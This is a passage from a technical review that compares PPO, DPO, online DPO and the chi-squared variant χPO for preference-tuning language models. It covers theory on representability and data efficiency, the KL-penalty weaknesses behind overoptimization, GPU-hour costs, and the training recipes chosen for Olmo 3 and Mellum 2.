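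Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between generation and verification: recognizing a good summary may be simpler than writing one. A reward model judges only finished responses. A policy has to choose each token with the rest of the response in mind. For a response that has reached token t, the value the best policy needs is

$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

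The average covers every way the reference policy might finish the response, so even a simple reward r can produce a complicated q*. DPO has to learn q* from the preference pairs, while the reward-model route learns r from the pairs and then trains the policy with RL, which needs no further human judgments. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so learning a good reward model may take fewer preference pairs than learning an equally good policy with DPO.

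Several results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of up to 25 summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a large network. A separate reward model also classified held-out pairs more accurately than a policy trained on the same data.

The researchers then looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, an online round raised the DPO policy's win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. In another test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording follows a human-written one. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human-written one, and anyone who knew it could copy it, so judging is as hard as writing. The online round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

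The results of both tests have other possible explanations. In one test, the reward model had no access to the human summaries, so its ROUGE-L labels may have been too inaccurate to help under any theory. In the other test, the two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, and GPT-4o wrote the training pairs.

A further experiment suggests that the source of the data explains part of the gap. When the reference policy wrote all the offline pairs and GPT-4o labeled them, an online round from the reference policy did only about as well as offline DPO. The original pairs came from a variety of models, so some of the six-point advantage may have come from training on the policy's own responses. This agrees with the DeepMind finding that offline data should stay close to the starting policy. But an online round from the DPO policy improved it further, so the reward model was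 still useful for judging an improved policy's responses.

Almost tripling the number of prompts in the online round barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples help only by making optimization easier. None of these experiments used PPO, so they test whether a reward model and new samples help, but not whether a policy-gradient loss does.

### When a network can't represent the right answer

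Shi and colleagues also assume exact training, and they add the assumption of unlimited preference data, but they don't assume that the networks can represent every reward function or policy. They judge a policy by its value V, the objective that PPO and DPO share, calculated with the true reward r* and a fixed β. How the two methods compare depends on whether the reward model can represent r* and whether the policy network can represent the policy with the highest V.

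| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy network can't** | Reward-model RL is at least as good | Either can win |

A small example shows how a weak policy network hurts DPO. A prompt has three responses, equally likely under the reference policy. Responses 1 and 2 each have a reward of 1, and response 3 has a reward of 0. The policy network is so limited that its implicit reward for response 3 is always the average of its implicit rewards for the other two.

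In DPO's training data, people prefer responses 1 and 2 to response 3. In this network, making response 1 more likely than response 3 makes response 2 less likely than response 3, so the model cannot satisfy both preferences. The DPO loss is lowest when all three responses have equal probability, whatever the value of β. Reward-model RL uses the true rewards and can put almost all the probability on response 1. At β = 0.1, its value is about 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

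If the policy is instead unrestricted and the reward model has the same restriction, the trained reward model assigns all three responses the same reward, so RL leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO finds the best policy, which divides nearly all the probability between responses 1 and 2 and has a value of about 0.96.

When the reward model and the policy are both too limited, reward-model RL and DPO tie if the two methods can express the same reward functions. If one can express more than the other, either method can win, and Shi and colleagues construct examples of both outcomes. The winner depends on whether the learned reward or DPO's implicit reward leads to the better policy.

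Weak policies are expected to be more common than weak reward models of the same size, because the policy has to represent q*. But developers can choose a small reward model or train it on little data, so reward-model RL won't necessarily win in practice.

### What online DPO can and can't fix

Online DPO changes which pairs the policy learns from. Whether that helps depends on how its updates differ from those that would raise V directly. Write Δr* for the true reward difference between two responses, Δr̂ for the difference in the policy's implicit reward, and g for the gradient of Δr̂. Up to a constant factor, the two update directions are

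$$\text{raising }V:\;\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[g\,(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r)\right]\qquad\text{DPO}:\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[g\,(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r))\right]$$

Offline DPO averages over the wrong pairs once the policy has moved, and fresh sampling fixes this. The logistic function σ causes a separate problem, because it shrinks errors in the estimated reward difference when two responses have rewards that are far apart. Suppose the true difference is 4 and the policy's estimate is 2. The error is 2, but it shrinks to 0.10 after σ is applied to both values. If the true difference is 1 and the estimate is 0, the original error is half as large, but the error after applying σ is 0.23.

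A sampling scheme called PILAF reduces this distortion by choosing pairs with large estimated differences more often. In effect, it divides each error by the slope of σ at the estimate. This works well for small errors, but in this example it gives errors of 0.96 and 0.92 instead of 2 and 1.

If the policy network can represent the best policy, these errors can shrink during training, which improves the approximation. Otherwise, some errors remain no matter how the training code chooses the pairs. Shi and colleagues prove that in that case, even online DPO with PILAF can do worse than reward-model RL with the true reward.

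Online DPO can have an advantage when both networks are too limited in the same way. The reward model is fitted once, with its errors traded off on responses from the reference policy, whereas online DPO can keep adjusting its implicit reward to suit the current policy. But in this analysis, online DPO also receives true preference labels for its new responses. In the experiments by Tang's and Swamy's groups, a learned model supplied those labels, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

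### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, DPO can do worse than reinforcement learning against a reward model, even when the policy and reward networks can both represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues prove this for a toy task with two-token responses. The true reward depends on only k of d features of the first token, plus a known term for the second. This simplicity can make the reward model easier to learn. A DPO policy's first-token probabilities also depend on what might follow, which can make all d features relevant.

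With n comparisons, the average squared error in estimated reward differences is of order

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\;\text{ for the reward model},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\;\text{ for DPO}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 features matter and there are 10 million comparisons. Ignoring constant factors, the reward model's error is about 0.000007 and DPO's is 0.0001, roughly 14 times as large. The DPO figure is a lower bound for any way of fitting the policy. The example uses so many comparisons because the proof of this bound requires their number to be at least on the order of the square of the number of features.

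The advantage shrinks when more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite work in which effective reward models used 4.2 to 7.5 percent of the available features. At 5 percent, or 50 features out of 1,000, DPO's error is only about three times as large.

The reward model's result also depends on a method that uses at most k features and is generally too slow to compute exactly for large problems. For a faster method, the paper proves only that the error is at most of order √(k log d / n). With 10 relevant features, this bound is about 0.0026, compared with 0.0001 for DPO. The faster method may do better than its bound, but the paper doesn't prove that it beats DPO when n is this large.

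### Tests on GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) with three random seeds and a dataset of safety-related prompts. They used a harmlessness reward model as the gold model. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer.

| Policy | Reward model | Better method |
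|---|---|---|
| Full | Gold model | Reward-model arm, clearly so when rewards were scaled up |
| Weakened | Gold model | Reward-model arm |
| Full | Weakened | Online DPO |
| Weakened | Weakened | Online DPO |

The first three results match the theory, which makes no general prediction for the fourth. But Shi and colleagues trained the reward-model arm on fresh pairs with a squared loss like the one in trajectory balance, rather than with PPO. They chose this loss for its stability. Online DPO also received exact preference probabilities from the gold model in every test. When the reward model was weak, online DPO therefore had much better feedback than the reward-model arm, an advantage it would not have if both methods learned from the same limited pairs.

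In a separate experiment, the researchers did give both methods the same data, training reward models and offline DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and comparing the quality of the rewards they learned. Reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of pairs fell, both for safety and for overall preference. This supports the claim about data efficiency, but the experiment didn't measure the quality of the resulting policies' responses.

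### Equal β is not equal KL

The theorems by Shi and colleagues compare V at a fixed β, while a matched-KL comparison uses only the gold score. Suppose method A has a gold score of 0.80 at 10 nats and method B has 0.70 at 2 nats. A has the higher V at β = 0.01 (0.70 against 0.68), but B has the higher V at β = 0.02 (0.66 against 0.60). Neither result shows which method would have the higher gold score at 5 nats.

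Some of the theorems do have consequences at equal KL. Among the policies a network can represent, the one with the highest V also has the highest gold score of any at the same KL. If the reward model can represent the true reward, exact RL finds that policy, so DPO can't beat RL at any KL that RL reaches. If the reward model is too limited but the policy network isn't, DPO finds that policy instead, so reward-model RL can't beat DPO at any KL that DPO reaches.

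These conclusions require exact training. In the 2023 sentiment experiment, PPO-GT scored below DPO at equal KL although it trained on the true reward.

Two methods can also differ in V without differing at equal KL. In the three-response example with the weak policy network, DPO never leaves the reference policy, so its KL is zero. The methods can't differ at zero KL because only the reference policy has zero KL. Reward-model RL has the higher V because it gains reward by moving about 1.1 nats away from the reference policy.

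The theorems are even less informative about which method declines more after its peak. They guarantee that one method is at least as good only when that method has effectively learned the true reward. It then has no errors to exploit, so its gold score doesn't fall as β decreases. Overoptimization requires a wrong reward, which can result from limited networks or limited data. With limited networks, the only general prediction is that two methods that can express the same reward functions produce the same policy at each β, so their curves would coincide.

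### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) study overoptimization caused by limited data. They ask whether the data contains too little information or existing methods use it badly, and argue that the KL penalty contributes to the problem.

KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it can remain small when a policy makes a very rare response common. For example, two policies can both be just over 1 nat from the reference policy. One keeps a set of responses that together have 35 percent of the reference probability and drops the rest. The other gives 10 percent of its probability to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million tries, and leaves the relative proportions of all other responses unchanged. Even 100,000 pairs of reference responses to the same prompt would probably not include the rare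 response, so its estimated reward would be little more than a guess.

Huang and colleagues measure this risk by averaging the ratio itself over the policy's responses:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

C is about 3 for the first policy and 10,000 for the second. Apart from a constant shift and scale, C equals the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. The paper proves that a reward model's error on a policy's responses is at most about √C times its error on the reference policy's responses. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages responses on which the reward model may be unreliable.

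χPO applies this penalty by changing one term in the DPO loss. It replaces log u with u + log u, where u = π/π_ref. At u = 10, the DPO term is 2.3 and the χPO term is 12.3, so χPO can fit a strong preference with a much smaller change in probability than DPO.

One of their examples shows the difference. A dataset has n pairs of responses from the reference policy. Half of that policy's responses are safe, with a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but nobody knows which. The remaining responses have a reward of 0. In about 14 percent of datasets, neither rare response appears, so the fitted reward may give the high score to the wrong one.

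Take n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, and suppose this mistake happens.

| Policy | Probability of the bad rare response | True average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.05% | 0.25 | 0 |
| DPO | 96% | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| χPO | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.7 |

DPO does far worse than the reference policy, but it also moves ten times as far from it as χPO does. When β is adjusted so that both policies are 0.52 nats from the reference, DPO's average reward is 0.47 and χPO's is 0.48. In this case, most of the benefit of χPO comes from drifting less at a given β. DPO's best average reward at any β is also 0.47, not far below the 0.50 that χPO reaches. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's disadvantage can be much greater in other cases, where no choice of β lets it learn efficiently.

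The same argument applies to reward-model RL. In this example, DPO's policy is exactly the one that RL with a KL penalty would produce from the same mistaken reward. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a chi-squared penalty to ordinary reward-model RL gives strong guarantees. The weakness they identify is therefore in the KL penalty, and a separate reward model doesn't remove it. New preference labels on the policy's own responses could remove it, because they would reveal the mistake in the reward.

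DPO can still need broader data than reward-model RL. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues, which relies on offline DPO failing to keep the policy close to the reference policy. The two results are compatible because a KL penalty may be too weak in both methods, and offline DPO may also fail to enforce it.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and three seeds. The table shows win rates at the end of training, as judged by GPT-4o.

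| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much less sensitive to long training and a small β, although its win rate also fell by the fourth pass at β = 0.05. The best scores in the table, 56.5 and 55.8 percent, are within the margin of error. At the same β, the χPO policy also stayed significantly closer to the reference policy. It may therefore have declined less because it had drifted less, and these results don't establish that it would have a higher win rate than DPO at equal KL.

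## What do the results imply for choosing a method?

The choice between PPO and DPO depends on how far the model needs to move from its starting point, how good the reward model is, what sampling and labels cost, and whether the developer can tell when quality has peaked.

### Stopping at the peak or somewhere past it

Peak quality matters most if a developer can measure quality and release the best checkpoint. Otherwise, the developer may train past the peak, so how far quality then falls matters more.

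These two criteria can favor different methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A improves the win rate by at most 20 points, at a KL divergence of 10 nats, and method B by at most 15 points, at 40 nats. Suppose also that both follow the curve that Gao and colleagues found for PPO, where the gain at any KL is the peak gain times u(1 − log u), with u = √(KL / peak KL).

| KL where training stops | Gain from A | Gain from B |
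|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 20 nats | 18.5 | 14.3 |
| 40 nats | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| 60 nats | 5.1 | 14.6 |
| 80 nats | −2.2 | 13.9 |

A is the better choice for a developer who can find the peak, because it gains 20 points instead of 15. B is better for a developer who doesn't know where the peak is and is equally likely to stop at any of the five KL values. Its average gain is 14.1 points, compared with 10.7 for A, and A can end up worse than the reference policy.

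The curves cross at about 32 nats. A developer who can't measure quality can still measure KL, and a firm limit of 20 nats would make A the better choice again. The limit doesn't have to be exact, because A's curve is fairly flat around its peak. But it is hard to know even roughly where the peak lies, since it varies with the model, the data and the reward model.

Even a rough quality test helps. A win rate measured on 256 prompts is precise enough to detect A's drop from 20 points to 5, but not its drop from 20 to 18.5.

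The evidence on real methods mostly concerns how high performance peaks, and it favors online training. There is no comparable evidence on how far PPO and DPO fall from their own peaks, so developers who can't find the peak can more safely base their decision on a KL limit.

### Which method suits which conditions?

The table gives a choice for each condition, with the main result behind it.

| Condition | Favored choice | Result behind it | How far it carries |
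|---|---|---|---|
| Small intended drift | Offline DPO or IPO, stopped early | Weakly constrained offline models usually did best within a quarter of an epoch (Rafailov and colleagues) | The choice saves money rather than improving quality, since online IPO still scored higher at most KL levels |
| Large intended drift | PPO or online DPO | Online IPO had the higher peak on all four tasks (Tang and colleagues) | Mostly 770-million-parameter models, with no PPO arm |
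| Reward model accurate on new responses | PPO, or online DPO with the reward model as labeler | Larger reward models gave PPO higher gold scores (Gao and colleagues) | A much larger reward model added only 0.6 points to a general benchmark average (Ivison and colleagues) |
| Weak reward model | Offline DPO, or online DPO with new labels from a better source | In theory, DPO is at least as good when the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward (Shi and colleagues) | In the supporting experiment, online DPO received its labels from the gold model |
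| Cheap sampling | PPO or online DPO on fresh responses | The two reached win rates of 86 and 85 percent (Noukhovitch and colleagues) | A 410-million-parameter model, with drift measured by perplexity |
| Costly sampling | Offline DPO, or online DPO that reuses older responses | Online DPO still learned from responses up to 63 updates old, while PPO learned very little (Noukhovitch and colleagues) | Policies of up to 2.8 billion parameters |
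| Fixed human labels | A reward model that labels responses from successive policies | This achieved 85 percent of iterative DPO's gain over offline DPO (Xiong and colleagues) | A 3-billion-parameter model, compared at best checkpoints rather than equal KL |
| Renewable labels | Iterative DPO | It beat offline DPO with the same total number of labels (Xiong and colleagues) | The new labels came from a gold model, not from people |

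The conditions for choosing a method can conflict, such as when a developer wants the policy to drift far from the reference model but has a weak reward model. The quality of the reward model should probably determine the choice then, because more online training against a bad proxy mainly exploits the proxy's errors.

A reward model may become less accurate as the policy drifts. Developers can check by asking people to compare a few hundred pairs of the current policy's responses and measuring how often the reward model agrees with them. With 400 pairs, an agreement rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If agreement has dropped well below its starting level, it is time to stop training the policy or to retrain the reward model on new labels.

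In the DeepMind experiments, a large difference in quality between the two responses in a pair didn't help offline training by itself. That difference was critical for the family of open models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter development model's benchmark average from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered it to 64.5.

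That comparison shows that DPO can learn from outside responses, but not that they are better than Olmo 3's own, because it had no arm with pairs written by Olmo 3. It also shows that developers should test the contrast within pairs as well as the pairs' closeness to the starting policy.

### What each method costs

Ordinary PPO holds four models in memory: the policy, reference policy, reward model and value network. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists this and the need to sample responses at every step among the reasons PPO requires so many computing resources. GRPO removes the value network.

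DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. A developer can run the reference policy over the dataset once, store its probabilities and then unload it. This halves peak memory, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though the saving will be smaller when most of the memory holds the optimizer's stored values, which only the model being trained needs. PPO can't compute these probabilities in advance because the policy generates the responses during training.

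Sampling makes a larger difference to computing time. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the GPU-hours for each training stage of Olmo 3. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write long reasoning first.

| Model | DPO, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,777 | 17 times |
| 7B Think | 286 | 9,760 | 34 times |
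| 32B Instruct | 775 | 5,706 | 7 times |
| 32B Think | 661 | 95,900 | 145 times |

Olmo 3's RL is a variant of GRPO that uses program checks and an AI judge, so these figures don't show how much compute PPO with a trained reward model needs. The best comparison for PPO is still the roughly eightfold difference in training time that Ivison and colleagues reported, which is close to the ratio for the 32B Instruct model.

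Response length explains much of the variation. The reasoning models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new ones. Better software can shorten this wait. Ettinger and colleagues raised sampling speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second on the same hardware, mostly by loading new weights while responses were still in progress. An older version of the policy therefore generates part of some responses, but the change didn't reduce accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that slightly outdated samples do little harm.

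In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the last few runs. The measurements by Morrison and colleagues fall within that range.

| Stage, all Olmo 3 models | Final runs, GPU-hours | Development, GPU-hours | Development per final hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 34 |
| RL | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 11 |

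RL took 59 times as many GPU hours as DPO in the final runs, but only 21 times as many once development is included, because the team used some of the compute DPO saved to run more experiments relative to its final runs. These totals leave out about 4.9 million hours on another type of GPU, which produced synthetic data for several stages, including the DPO pairs. DPO doesn't sample during training, so the responses it learns from have to be generated separately.

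Offline DPO and PPO with a fixed reward model can use the same preference pairs, so neither has an advantage in labeling cost. Iterative DPO needs new judgments in every round, which are expensive from people but cheap from a model. Olmo 3's Qwen pairs needed no judgments because the developers assumed that the larger model's response was better.

### What developers of recent models chose

The reports on three model families from 2025 and 2026 describe two different recipes.

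| Model | Training after supervised fine-tuning | Source of the RL reward |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (January 2025) | DPO, then RL | Program checks |
| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | DPO, then RL | Program checks and an AI judge |
| Mellum 2 (May 2026) | RL | Program checks |

None of them relied on DPO alone or on online preference training. The Allen Institute for AI made both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so this is too small a sample to represent the field.

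Ettinger and colleagues tested the order of stages on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with one run per recipe.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| RL | 71.9 |
| DPO, then RL | 74.1 |

DPO alone scored 0.8 points higher than RL alone at a small fraction of the cost, but the gap could be noise because each result comes from a single run. Combining the two did best. One possible explanation, from the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, is that training on outside responses can introduce behavior that a model doesn't yet produce reliably, while training on its own responses corrects the mistakes it makes.

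The Olmo 3 team found that more preference pairs did not always improve DPO, so they tuned the size of the dataset and stopped training early. But they continued the best RL run of the 32B Think model for another 21 days after the model's first release, and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. This is consistent with offline training reaching its peak sooner. However, the RL stage used mostly checkable rewards, so the result doesn't show that PPO against a learned reward model could have run as long.

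*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the same sequence of DPO and then RL. The developers used PPO with rewards from programs that check the outputs, and later switched to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter model, which removed the need for a reward model in that stage. Mellum 2's developers went directly from supervised fine-tuning to a GRPO variant. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so they avoided a learned reward model whose noise might dominate the updates.

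According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers still use DPO because it performs only slightly worse than RL and lets them test changes to the data quickly. Lambert expects the growth of RL for reasoning models to increase investment in RL for preference tuning.

These choices provide little evidence about quality at equal KL. The main text of *Olmo 3* plots rewards and benchmark scores against training progress but includes no reward-KL curve. The team also removed the KL penalty from RL because this allowed larger updates and, in their experience, did not cause overoptimization or instability.

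Without KL values, some results are hard to interpret. In the 32B Instruct model, the RL stage raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 35.2 to 67.8 percent, but lowered the length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 69.7 to 59.8 percent. The model may have drifted too far from the DPO model, or training may have rewarded other skills more than chat quality. A plot of both scores against KL from the DPO model would show whether chat quality began to fall within the first few nats or only later.

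### When a program checks the answer

For some tasks, a program can replace the learned reward model, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. This removes the learned model's errors, which drive overoptimization in the gold-model experiments, but quality can still fall for other reasons while the training reward rises.

A check on a model's output can be incomplete. For some of the Olmo 3 coding problems, models wrote both the tests and the sample solutions. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80 percent of the tests, then deleted the tests the solution had failed. A wrong program could pass all the remaining tests, so the test suite is still a proxy for correctness.

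A model can also overfit to its training problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes RL on Dafny, a programming language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. Average reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.581 at step 430. Later in the run, which made about 13 passes through the data, performance on training and held-out problems diverged. The same verifier scored both sets, so a faulty learned reward can't explain the gap.

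Finally, training can damage qualities that the program doesn't check. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise instructions, scores on that skill rose while chat scores fell. Adding mathematics, code and chat preserved both. The mixed run had lower training reward in each domain than a run trained on that domain alone, but it did as well or better on benchmarks. The chat reward, however, came from an AI judge, which is another learned proxy that the model could exploit.

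Program checks also let the developer measure task quality easily and fairly reliably on held-out problems, so it makes sense to choose the method with the highest peak quality and stop training at that peak. PPO, GRPO and online DPO are all candidates, since a program can both score single responses and label pairs. Sampling may not be the main use of compute, however. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that running the checks can take up most of the training compute when programs are slow or test suites are large.
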